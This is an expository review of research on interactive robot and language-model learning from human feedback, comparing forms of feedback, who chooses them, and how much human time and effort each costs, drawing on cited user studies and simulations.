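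The two sides can also share the decision to intervene. In Anand and Saisubramanian's version of a correction, the robot picks the situation and shows what it would do, and the person decides whether to change it. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* reverses the roles with a robot that accepts both feedback and advice about its next action, and can question the person's input when it is confident enough in its own judgement.

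### A robot that picks the situation and the form

Anand and Saisubramanian's full method, adaptive feedback selection, lets the robot choose both what to ask about and in what form. The robot knows its task but not which of its actions cause side effects. The feedback labels actions as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The robot then learns in rounds:

1. It sorts situations into groups with similar features, such as vases on carpet and vases on a hard floor.
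2. It compares the latest feedback in each group with what it had predicted. It takes more of the next batch of questions from groups where its predictions were worse, and at least one from every group.
3. It scores the forms of feedback and uses the best one for the whole batch.
4. It trains a classifier on all the feedback so far, which also predicts labels for actions that nobody has judged.

The robot stops when it has used up its budget or, in the later version, when its predictions are close enough to the feedback. It then plans a route that balances the task against the predicted penalties.

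To measure how wrong a prediction was, the robot uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × log(p / q),

where p is the share of actions in a situation that the feedback puts in each category, q is the share the robot predicted, and the sum runs over the three categories. If the shares match, D is zero. In the Anand and Saisubramanian journal version of 2026, this creates a blind spot, because the shares don't record which action is harmful. If the person says that moving left would break the vase and the robot predicts that moving right would, each has one harmful action out of four, so the robot counts its prediction as perfect.

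As before, each form's score is the chance of an answer divided by the product of the gap and the cost, plus a bonus for forms the robot has seldom received. The gap is the same divergence, measured after the robot has trained on the new feedback. In the 2024 formula the gap is in the denominator, so a larger gap lowers the score, even though Anand and Saisubramanian call the gap the form's information gain and describe the robot as maximising it. Their journal version appears to keep the gap in the denominator.

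Moving the gap from the denominator to the numerator can change which form of feedback is chosen. Suppose corrections have a gap of 0.5 and approvals a gap of 0.1, and the two forms cost the same and are equally likely to get an answer. With the gap in the denominator, approvals score five times as high as corrections, before the bonus. Moving it to the numerator would reverse that ratio.

Favouring a small gap makes some sense, because it can mean that the robot learned well from that form, but it can also mean that the robot had nothing to learn from it. When a person approves actions that the robot already considered safe, little or no gap remains, so approval gets a high score. The gaps in the 2024 algorithm also start at zero, so the formula divides by zero for any form the robot hasn't tried. The experiments therefore test this particular rule and are weak evidence about expected information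 gain as Jeon and colleagues or Ghosal and colleagues use it.

### Simulated vases and puddles

Anand and Saisubramanian first tested adaptive feedback selection on simulated people who always answered accurately. One robot crossed a city with grass and puddles, another moved among vases, and a third pushed a box through hazard zones. The comparison methods included always using the form that took the person the least effort, always using the form most likely to get an answer, picking situations at random, and Ghosal and colleagues' method, which picks the form by expected information gain. With adaptive feedback selection, the robots caused about as little damage as with the best of these methods, or less.

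The learner also took longer routes, presumably because it avoided some harmless ground. In the city, where each move carried a one-point penalty, its average penalty per trip was 64.8 points, compared with 40.1 for Ghosal and colleagues' method and 51.4 for a robot that knew all the side effects in advance. The learner's averages are not very stable. Between the 2024 version of the paper and the journal version, they rose from 49.2 to 64.8 for the city and fell from 63.0 to 52.7 for the vases, while the figures for the comparison methods did not change.

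The 2024 simulations also included single forms of feedback and pairs. Corrections were the best single form. Approvals needed many more answers but worked considerably better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations before corrections worked better for pushing the box, while the reverse order worked better with the vases. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that designers usually can't find the right order beforehand, so the robot should choose as it goes. However, their main comparison didn't include a robot that followed a fixed order, and fixed orders were hard to beat in earlier simulations by other researchers.

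### Thirty people and a robot arm

The journal version of Anand and Saisubramanian's paper adds a study with 30 people aged 18 to 72, recruited from the general public. A robot arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting something fragile with the toy counted as mild damage, and hitting it with the box counted as severe.

Participants first practised four queries in each of four forms: approval, comparison, correction, and demonstration of a single safe move. They rated how likely they would be to answer each form and how much effort it took, which gave the robot a personal estimate of costs and answer rates. Everyone then taught the robot under four methods, in varied order:

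| Method | What the robot selected by calculation | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | Situations and form | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Same method, random situations | Form only | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Same method, demonstrations only | Situations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | Form, by expected information gain | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |

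The penalty measures the side effects of the robot's final behaviour. The last two columns show participants' ratings of their own workload and of the robot's competence. Removing either the robot's choice of situations or its choice of feedback form raised the penalty by about seven points, so choosing the situations mattered at least as much as choosing the form.

Adaptive feedback selection was only 1.17 points better than Ghosal and colleagues' method, and its own standard error was 1.21. The paper reports no significance test for penalties, and a difference that small could easily be chance. People also rated the two robots as similarly competent. Both methods let the learner pick the form of feedback, so the study can't show whether the learner should have that choice.

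The fixed-form condition doesn't settle the question either, because it used only demonstrations. Corrections had been the best single form in the 2024 simulations, so a robot that asked only for corrections might have done better.

The paper concludes that adaptive selection reduces workload, but the evidence is thin. Among the methods, the only significant difference in workload was between Ghosal and colleagues' method and the version with random situations. Among the four forms of feedback, it was between approval (2.11) and demonstration (2.62). All these ratings are near the bottom of a seven-point scale, and the study did not measure how long the teaching took.

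Participants also rated how well the robot's choice of forms matched their preferences. Adaptive feedback selection averaged 3.79 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, and did not differ significantly from the other methods. The score is modest given that the robot had each person's ratings of every form. People may want something from a form besides low effort, such as the chance to explain themselves, or they may not care much which form they use.

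### When people pick the form

People seem to have preferences about what to ask when they are the ones learning. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three kinds of question. A robot can ask whether an attempt is right, ask for a demonstration, or ask whether some feature of the task matters. To see which kinds come naturally, Cakmak had volunteers play the robot and question a human instructor about a simple task. About 82% of the volunteers' questions were about features, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*.

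A question about features asks for a little language feedback, which most simulations of choosing the form of feedback leave out. Such questions also helped in the work of Bullard and colleagues, whose robot gained most from asking which of its measurements mattered. A person who asks about features can understand almost any answer, but a robot needs a name for the feature and a way to measure it.

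There is less evidence about how well teachers choose. Anand and Saisubramanian cite a study of attitudes in which people were generally willing to use more than one form of feedback, but people who are willing to use several forms may still be poor at picking the right one. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) started from people's evaluations of a robot's behaviour and compared adding further kinds of input with using one kind alone or switching between kinds. Anand and Saisubramanian cite it as support for combining forms.

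None of these experiments compared teachers who freely choose the form of feedback with a learner that chooses it. Cakmak and Thomaz varied the examples, the Simon study varied the timing, and the robot-arm study either let the robot choose the form or kept it fixed.

### Showing the teacher what the learner knows

A teacher may choose badly only because they cannot see the learner's progress. One remedy is for the learner to reveal more and leave the choice with the teacher. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz reasoned that questions do this by showing where the learner is uncertain. They had the robot Simon ask questions with gestures. The 24 participants were better at judging Simon's accuracy when it asked questions than when it stayed silent.

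But a robot's question can also mislead people about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question it can ask might be whether its owner prefers a low route that stacks the dishes or a high route that doesn't. The answer will tell the robot a lot about height, but the owner will think that the robot is still confused about stacking.

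Their robot therefore models what the owner will infer from its questions. It expects the owner to assume that it is still unsure about any feature that differs between the two options and has learned any feature that stays the same. It then looks for comparisons that both inform it and give the owner an accurate picture of what it has learned, such as two routes at different heights that both stack the dishes. In simulations and user studies, this robot learned as quickly as one that chose questions only for how informative they were to the robot. People learned no more about that other robot's progress from its questions than from random ones. The feedback was always a comparison, which the robot chose as the learner.

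*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) left every choice to the teacher and varied only what the teacher could see. In an online study, 87 people taught a learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. In one version, the learner showed where it expected each object to go before the teacher placed it.

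The effect of seeing the learner's guesses depended on the learner. Some learners started out strongly biased towards the closest bin. Teachers who could see their guesses gave more examples of the other rule, and the learner ended up more accurate. When the learner started without a bias, seeing its guesses made no difference to its accuracy, though teachers judged better what it had learned. Other learners lacked the features they needed to represent the rule. Teachers who could see their guesses gave more examples, and the learner ended up less accurate. The guesses did help these teachers see how little the learner had understood, but only after they had spent extra effort teaching a rule it couldn't learn.

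Huang and colleagues repeated the lesson in person with 17 students and a robot that showed its guess only by turning its head towards a bin. Nine students worked out what the gaze meant, and the robot learned more from them with the gaze than without it. The others thought the robot was watching the objects or nodding, and their teaching did not improve. In both studies everyone taught without the signal first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But practice alone wouldn't explain why only the people who understood the gaze improved.

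A learner's questions might also teach people to choose better examples later. Hou and Eiben had 26 people use a joystick to push a simulated cube past an obstacle. Each person gave ten successful demonstrations from starting positions they chose, ten from positions the robot chose, and ten more from positions they chose. They then taught a similar task with a second obstacle. For half the participants, the robot first chose positions near the goal, then positions further away. For the other half, it asked for demonstrations wherever it was most uncertain. The study therefore compared two ways for the learner to choose the content of the feedback, which always took the form of demonstrations.

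With the gradual order, the robot-led lesson took about 40% as long, and the typical person failed five times instead of eleven. Part of the reduction probably comes from shorter distances near the goal. Reported workload did not differ significantly. Eight of the 13 people in the gradual group recognised the robot's strategy, and seven said they adopted it when they chose positions again. In the other group, only one of 13 recognised that the robot was asking where it lacked confidence.

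After the robot-led lesson, people's own demonstrations produced a median success rate of 90% in the gradual group and 0% in the other group. On the new task, the rates were 45% and 0%. These differences overstate how much people's teaching changed, because each group's demonstrations trained a different learning algorithm. With demonstrations by the same expert, the gradual group's algorithm had reached 100% on the first task and the other only about 40%.

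A fairer measure compares each person's second set of self-chosen demonstrations with their first. By that measure, the median success rate rose by 15 percentage points in the gradual group and did not rise in the other group. Some of the gain may still come from the algorithm's ability to use better demonstrations, and ten of the 26 participants had extensive experience with machine learning. If the result holds for ordinary owners, a robot could direct the first few lessons in an order they can follow, then let them choose the examples.

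## Timed studies: what each form yields per minute of human work

Several studies have timed teachers giving feedback or measured their workload on a scale, but most measured either the time or the resulting improvement well, not both. The studies are small, and those on text date from 2009 to 2012, before large language models. Even so, they contradict some of the assumptions used in simulations about how much time or effort feedback takes.

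### How long an answer takes

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons timed 144 people as they gave four forms of feedback. Half worked on landing a spacecraft in a simple video game, and half on captions for photographs.

| Form | Landing task | Caption task | Preference (landing, captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a one-word caption | 1st, 3rd |
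| Comparison | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions | 2nd, 2nd |
| Approval | Thumbs up or down for one video | Thumbs up or down for one caption | 3rd, 1st |
| Marking | Select the best stretch of a video | Select the parts of the photo that justify a caption | 4th, 4th |

Marking took the longest in both tasks, and people rated it the most frustrating and the most mentally demanding. In the landing task, comparisons also took longer than demonstrations, probably because people had to watch two videos before choosing, while a demonstration lasted only as long as one landing. Fitzgerald and colleagues had assumed the opposite for INQUIRE, counting a demonstration as twice the effort of a comparison, even in a landing game. With captions, which people can read at a glance, comparisons and demonstrations did not differ significantly in time.

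Koppol and colleagues had expected forms with more possible responses to be harder, and demonstrations have by far the most. They suggest that people take shortcuts and never consider most of the possible flights. But the study didn't train a learner on the answers, so the quick demonstrations may have been poor ones, such as flights that ended in a crash. When Cui and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, they found no work that directly studied how such differences in burden affect what the learner learns.

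The study also shows that mental load is hard to measure. While they worked, people had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions were supposed to indicate a heavy load. In the caption task, people reacted fastest during marking, the form they rated as hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people had more chances to attend to the circle because marking took so long.

These results help answer whether a teacher should mark errors or correct them. Marking a video took only a few slider movements but was the slowest form, so people must have spent most of the time deciding what to mark. Kreutzer and Riezler counted clicks and keystrokes, which leaves out that time. Correcting a sentence also requires finding the errors, so marking should still be quicker, but by less than their count suggests. The comparison is indirect because Koppol and colleagues asked people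 to mark what was good, which may be harder to identify than an error.

### Getting more out of each answer

A choice between two videos gives the learner at most one bit, however long the videos last. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tried to get more from the same viewing time by letting people show on a slider how strongly they preferred one video. The slider had 21 positions, compared with three answers for the ordinary choice (the first video, the second, or "about equal"). In two studies, with 18 and 14 people, a robot used ten answers of each kind to learn how each person wanted it to serve a drink.

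The robot predicted people's later answers significantly better from slider answers than from choices, but people rated its final behaviour about the same with either. When the robot picked informative questions, the average rating was 4.5 out of 5 with the slider and 4.2 with the choice. With random questions, the averages were 3.6 and 3.9. Neither difference was significant. People also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.6 in the second study, compared with 4.6 for the choice.

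Wilde and colleagues did not report how long the answers took, but their simulation of a car shows how much slower the slider could afford to be. With informative questions, ten slider answers earned the car 98% of the best possible reward, and so did twenty choices. The slider therefore has the higher yield per minute as long as an answer takes less than

20 / 10 = 2 times as long.

People have to watch both videos either way, so moving a slider is unlikely to double the time. The assumed gain per answer is harder to support, because the simulated people placed the slider as the learner's model predicted, with small random errors, and the ratings from real people show little sign of such a large advantage.

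Another way to save time is to show people one video instead of two. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, had ten people teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on the stove. For 20 queries they watched two attempts and picked one, and for another 20 they watched one attempt and typed a comment, such as "move farther from the stove".

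The learner treats the comment as a comparison between the attempt it showed and an imagined attempt that follows the comment. It also assumes that the person mentioned the change that mattered most, so it ranks this imagined attempt above ones that follow other comments the person could have made. Jeon and colleagues treat instructions in much the same way.

A comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison on average, including the typing. To see what this could be worth, suppose each comment asks for more or less of one of the three features Yang and colleagues used for this task: speed, distance from the pan, and success with the spoon. That makes six possible comments, which can carry at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Per minute, relative to a comparison, the most a comment could yield is

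2.6 / 0.887 = 2.9 times as much.

The real advantage is probably smaller, since people's comments contain errors and aren't spread evenly over the six possibilities. Still, people rated the robot's behaviour significantly better over the 20 comments than over the 20 comparisons. Yang and colleagues also report a score 23.9% higher for comments, but this is an average over survey questions about the experience, so dividing it by minutes would not give a rate of learning.

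Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time that comments took, and only one with the time that comparisons took. Yet eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments. Composing a comment may take more thought than picking a video, even when it takes less time. The timings also exclude the preparation the robot needed. Yang and colleagues first collected 321 attempts and nearly 500 sentences to train it to relate words to movements, and it could use comments only about objects that appeared in that material. Such preparation is worthwhile if many people teach the same robot, but not if one owner has to do it for one kitchen.

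### When comparisons wear people out

The cost of an answer matters most to people who tire quickly. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things for a meal, then said how fast it should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing. They did this in three ways, in varied order:

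| Method | Average time | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Picked a level for each setting in seven situations |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | Spoke or typed 73 words on average |
| Comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | Finished about 41 of 153 pairs |

A comparison took 30 × 60 / 41 = 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken about 112 minutes. In the 376 seconds that people spent on free comments, they could have made

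376 / 44 = 8.5 comparisons.

The comparison method was easy to beat because it went through all 153 pairs. A learner that picked its pairs would need far fewer, but it would have to finish in eight or nine comparisons to take as little time as the comments.

People reported less burden from comments than from comparisons on every part of the NASA workload scale. They also rated comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although the questionnaire took only two-thirds as long. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who was exhausted from having just done the comparisons.

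The robot's gain per minute of human work is unknown. A language model turned each person's comments into rules for the robot, and participants mostly agreed that their own rules were appropriate. But the researchers did not test the resulting behaviour against what the other two methods would have produced, partly because no participant finished the comparisons. For a robot with three known settings, the questionnaire seems the best use of a short session. Shankar and colleagues object that someone has to write a new questionnaire for each robot or situation, which moves the work from the teacher to the designer.

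### Words or documents, as the teacher likes

*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) presents DUALIST, a program that learns to sort documents into categories such as baseball and hockey. It is one of the few systems in which the teacher chooses the form of feedback and the learner selects the queries. One side of the screen shows the documents the program classifies with the least confidence. The other lists the words it predicts will be most informative, such as "pitcher" or "bases", under the category each seems to fit. The teacher can label documents, label words or type in new words, in any order.

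Labelling a word is a small piece of language feedback, because it states a rule about every document that contains the word. It is also fast:

| Action | Average time |
|---|---|
| Label a word the learner suggested | 3.2 seconds |
| Type in a new word | 5.9 seconds |
| Label a document | 10.8 seconds |
| Skip a document | 9.9 seconds |

An earlier study by Druck and colleagues (2009), which Settles cites, also found that words take less time to label than documents. The first two rows show that thinking of a word took about 1.8 times as long as judging a suggested one, so the learner's suggestions saved time. But a teacher who already had a good word in mind lost less than three seconds by typing it.

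Settles also measured how well the program did with only the ten best words for each category and no labelled documents. It sorted 96.9% of baseball and hockey messages correctly, and 72.0% of film reviews into positive and negative. Labelling 20 words at 3.2 seconds each takes 64 seconds. If guessing gets half of the documents right, the improvement per minute is

(96.9 − 50) / (64 / 60) = 44 percentage points for the sports messages, and

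(72.0 − 50) / (64 / 60) = 21 percentage points for the film reviews.

These figures are optimistic because Settles picked the words with a program that had access to all the correct labels. In the same 64 seconds, a teacher could have labelled about six documents.

A real session gives a lower rate. One person spent ten minutes labelling words and messages to teach DUALIST to recognise English posts on Twitter, and it reached 85.2% accuracy. About 65% of the posts were in English, so a program that always answered "English" would have been right 65% of the time. The improvement was

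(85.2 − 65) / 10 = 2 percentage points per minute.

The task was different, and the average includes the later minutes, when each label adds less. A yield per minute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the length of the session.

In the main experiment, five members of Settles's research group taught DUALIST to sort three collections of documents, for six minutes at a time. DUALIST learned faster in 13 of 15 sessions when they could label both words and documents than when they could label only documents. They mostly labelled words for the first three minutes, then moved towards documents without being told to. Settles suggests that they had run out of obvious words. A simulation supports this. When a program had to label 100 words for a collection of news articles, the extra words lowered accuracy because they included poor clues, such as "south" for articles about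 company takeovers. People seem to notice when a form of feedback is no longer much use.

The two exceptions show what can go wrong when the teacher chooses. One person labelled only four words, all of which he had typed in himself, and never answered the learner's questions about words. Another found the words for one category easiest, and 71% of his word labels were for that category, so the learner began to put too many documents in it. Even then, the result was about as good as with labelling documents alone.

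The experiment compared two forms of feedback with one. It didn't include a version in which the learner decided whether to ask about a word or a document, so it doesn't show who should choose. The accuracy figures are also out of date, since a current language model could sort these documents without any labels, but people still read a word faster than a document.

### Fewer questions without less work

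Asking people fewer questions doesn't always save them time. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, considered adding active learning to its text-labelling software. In *Active Learning with a Human in the Loop* (2012), Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok explain why they decided against it.

They begin with a typical success. A program that recognises handwritten digits needed 4,020 random examples to reach 96% accuracy, but only 2,020 when it asked about the digits it was least sure of. This saves time unless the chosen digits take

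4,020 / 2,020 = 1.99 times as long to label,

which is unlikely for digits. It is more likely for sentences, some of which are much longer and more complicated than others.

Clancy and colleagues then simulated a learner that had to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Nearly every way of choosing sentences was clearly better than picking at random when they counted how many sentences the teacher labelled. But most of these methods favoured long sentences, probably because a sentence with several names gives the learner several chances to be wrong, and the advantage was much smaller when they counted words instead. One common method, which picks the sentences whose labels the learner is least confident about, did no better than random selection until the teacher had labelled several thousand words.

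The saving from active learning disappeared once the researchers accounted for the time people actually spent working. In their experiments with human annotators, labelling times varied widely and were hard to predict, although the number of edits gave a reasonable estimate. This lends some support to Kreutzer and Riezler's practice of counting edits to measure the effort of a correction. People might also have to wait while the active learning program retrained and picked the next batch.

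The problem depends on what the learner asks about. In Settles's sessions with documents only, people took 10.0 seconds to label a document the learner had chosen and 12.3 seconds to label a random one. They also skipped more of the learner's documents, 5.9 per session compared with 2.5. Multiplying by the average time per skip gives the time they lost:

5.9 × 10.7 = 63 seconds with the learner's documents, and

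2.5 × 15.4 = 39 seconds with random documents.

People thus spent about one minute of each six-minute session on learner-chosen documents that they declined to label. A count of labels would leave out that minute, but the learner still did better with it included.

### One expert and one novice

The best arrangement can also differ between two people doing the same job. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists as they labelled the grammatical role of each morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, in texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The expert was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The novice was an experienced linguist but new to Uspanteko, and used a dictionary.

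Each linguist worked under six conditions. Either the learner chose the clauses it was least sure about, or the linguist received clauses in random or original order. In half of the conditions, the program also suggested labels, which changed the form of feedback because the linguist confirmed or corrected the program's answer instead of working from a plain list of labels.

The expert taught the program best when the program chose the clauses, and gained little from suggestions. The novice taught it best with random clauses and suggestions. A plausible explanation is that the clauses that were hard for the program were also hard for the novice, who had to look things up, while the expert could answer them quickly. But with only one expert and one novice, the difference could also come from personal habits. Both did much better with their best arrangement than when they worked through the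 texts in order without help, which was the normal practice in documenting languages.

The novice's best arrangement seemed to beat the expert's per morpheme, but the expert's was clearly better per hour. With suggestions and randomly chosen clauses, the novice needed about six hours to overtake the expert working through clauses in order without help.

Baldridge and Palmer also ran simulations, which show that the unit used to measure labeling effort can exaggerate the benefit of letting the learner choose. Compared with random selection, the learner's choices reduced overall error by 7.9% when effort was measured in clauses, but by only 4.6% when it was measured in morphemes. In the sessions with people, even counting morphemes overstated the benefit compared with measuring time, because the learner picked morphemes that were harder to label.

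### Choosing the next form by the clock

Whoever chooses the form of feedback can use figures like these to weigh gain against time. In DUALIST, labelling a document took 3.4 times as long as labelling a suggested word (10.8 / 3.2), so a teacher should keep labelling words until the next document would teach the program more than 3.4 times as much as the next word. Few documents will meet that threshold early on, while words like "pitcher" are still available, but almost any document will once the list is down to words like "south".

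The yield per minute of each form has to be measured with the person and the screen in use. The evidence from Koppol and colleagues suggests that comparisons will be slow if a robot shows its owner long videos, and that a short demonstration might work better if the controls are easy. If the robot can show two still pictures, comparisons may be the better choice. A learner that assumes the expert linguist's speed will give the novice questions that take too long. The time each form takes also changes during a session. Baldridge and Palmer note that a hard example probably takes longer early on than it would after practice, so a form that seems slow in the first few minutes may deserve a second try. Fatigue, however, slows people down as the session goes on.

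A learner can easily time each answer, update its estimates of how long each form of feedback takes, and estimate how much the next answer would add. But timing alone can't distinguish careful thought from a tired hand, and the participants with paralysis preferred the slower comments to the faster questionnaire on some measures of workload. The teacher can feel that strain but usually can't judge how informative the next answer would be.

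DUALIST's screen uses some of both kinds of knowledge, because the learner offers its best questions in each form and the teacher picks the form. DUALIST also recorded every label, so it could have helped the two people whose sessions went badly. It could have warned one that most of his words came from a single category, and told the other that he had left all its questions about words unanswered.

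## Language models: experiments and records of use

Teachers using DUALIST could label words as well as documents because Settles had built a screen for each. A language model needs much less preparation because it can read a comment on almost any subject and reply with a question that nobody wrote in advance. This gives both the teacher and the learner more forms of feedback to choose from. The choice comes up when a developer trains a model for all users and when one user tries to tell it what they want.

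### Interviews, prompts and examples

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared having a model interview people with having them write instructions or label examples. Each of the 388 participants had about five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

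| Method | Who chose the content | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | The person | Wrote a paragraph about what they wanted |
| Random examples (articles only) | Nobody | Labelled articles drawn at random |
| Varied examples (articles only) | The learner | Labelled articles from 15 groups, taken in turn |
| Invented examples | The learner | Judged cases that the model made up |
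| Yes-or-no questions | The learner | Answered questions such as whether they liked articles about health |
| Open questions | The learner | Answered in their own words |

GPT-4 asked the questions, read what each person had provided, and estimated how likely they were to say yes to a set of new cases. Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers. They measured this after every minute, so a method scored higher if GPT-4's estimates improved early. They did not count the time people spent waiting for the model.

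The interviews scored higher than written prompts in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written prompts on all three subjects, though the difference on the moral one was not significant. For articles, open questions were also significantly better than either way of labelling examples. People generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, or about equally demanding.

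The email task suggests that written prompts can fail because people may discover their own rule only when they see a case. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. On this task, GPT-4 predicted people's answers slightly worse with their written prompts than with no information about the people, although the difference could be noise.

This is fairly direct evidence for letting the learner lead, because people had similar time and the measure was how well the model predicted their decisions. But the people who wrote prompts got no reply. Nobody wrote a paragraph first and then answered questions about what it left out, which would have been closer to the split that worked so well for Cakmak and Thomaz. GPT-4 is also far behind current models at asking questions and interpreting prompts.

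The best form may also depend on how clearly people already know what they want. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts as ways for social media users to set up their own filters. Participants with general, well-defined preferences found prompts easiest. Those with more intuitive preferences found it natural to label examples, and tended to trust the algorithm to find the pattern more than they trusted themselves to describe it. Only the teacher knows from the start whether they can state their rule, which is a reason to let them pick the first form.

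### An hour of questions about the person

Li and colleagues' interviewer was given the kind of decision it would have to predict. Su, Liu and Hu tested a more general interview in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026). A language model asked 46 adults ten questions about themselves, each on a different area of psychology, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants typed for about an hour. They then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

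| What GPT-5 knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten questions | 39.5% |
| Those answers and the follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Simply guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%, so the hour of typing gained nothing measurable.

The study also tested whether letting the learner choose its follow-up questions helps. Twenty-six participants also answered the same four fixed follow-ups. GPT-5 was right 40.2% of the time with the follow-ups the model had chosen and 39.4% with the fixed ones, which is not a reliable difference. The fixed questions produced somewhat shorter transcripts, so the comparison slightly favoured the learner's choice. However, participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, which may have influenced what they wrote.

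Su and colleagues had another model examine GPT-5's mistakes on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of the mistakes, it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The transcripts did raise accuracy in identifying participants' personality types from 33% to 54%, but what the interviewer learned about their personalities didn't determine what they would choose.

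An interview seems to work better when it covers the decisions the model will have to make. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) used interviews with 30 participants about their taste in images to predict their ratings. Without the interviews, the system lost its advantage over a standard image-rating network. Su and colleagues also cite work in which adaptive questions helped only when the learner could ask very few.

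Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions and reports the best results so far on standard tests of preference interviews. But language models played the users in those tests, and real people may be less forthcoming.

### Questions before an answer

A user who wants a poem or a pair of earbuds is unlikely to answer a long series of questions first, so assistants usually ask one or two before starting the task. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) includes a user study in which 75 people worked with a model on a story, a poem or a personal essay. When the researchers prompted a model to explore people's intentions first, some participants said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", but participants also felt it "wasted time" before it started writing. They were happier with a model trained to offer suggestions while it wrote,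 though some found its options overwhelming.

An assistant's questions can also affect how carefully people check its recommendations. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. For half the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. Everyone saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock installation scheduled in two weeks when the person needed it within one.

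| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding and requesting changes | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They spent about 46 seconds less on each recommendation, not counting the time spent answering the questions. But they accepted more of both the faulty and the sound recommendations.

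Some of this extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations matched the preferences people had just stated, while the other group got options picked at random. The location of the fault gives stronger evidence that people had become less careful. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23% of cases when it concerned one of those topics, compared with 37% when it didn't. Someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves may assume the assistant has got the rest of the installation right.

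A learner that asks questions may therefore get fewer corrections afterwards. Its designer should weigh that loss against what the questions reveal, especially if people's corrections are the main protection against its mistakes.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers who train a model on human feedback usually fix the form as a comparison between two answers to the same request, so the learner can choose only which pair to show. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind project, describe a learner that makes this choice as follows:

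1. For each request, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model scores each answer with 100 small networks that started from different random settings.
3. For every pair, each network converts its two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. It uses the same choice formula as Jeon and colleagues, with a β of 1.
4. The learner calculates the variance of the 100 probabilities, which measures how much the networks disagree, and shows the pair with the highest variance.
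5. After 64 requests, it updates the reward model and the language model on the choices, then starts again.

An invented example with four networks shows what the variance adds:

| Pair | Predicted chance that people prefer the first answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical answers | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A sound answer and nonsense | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 |
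| A brief answer and a thorough one | 90%, 10%, 90%, 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

The networks' average prediction is about even for both the first and third pairs, but the third is the only one where a person's choice would show which networks were wrong.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this learner matched an ordinary method that collected 200,000 comparisons before it updated the language model. Only part of this tenfold saving came from the choice of pairs. Updating the model as the choices arrived also helped, since a version that did this but picked pairs at random still did much better than the ordinary method. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. The choices came from a reward model trained on real people's ratings, so the results don't reflect raters getting tired or skipping difficult pairs.

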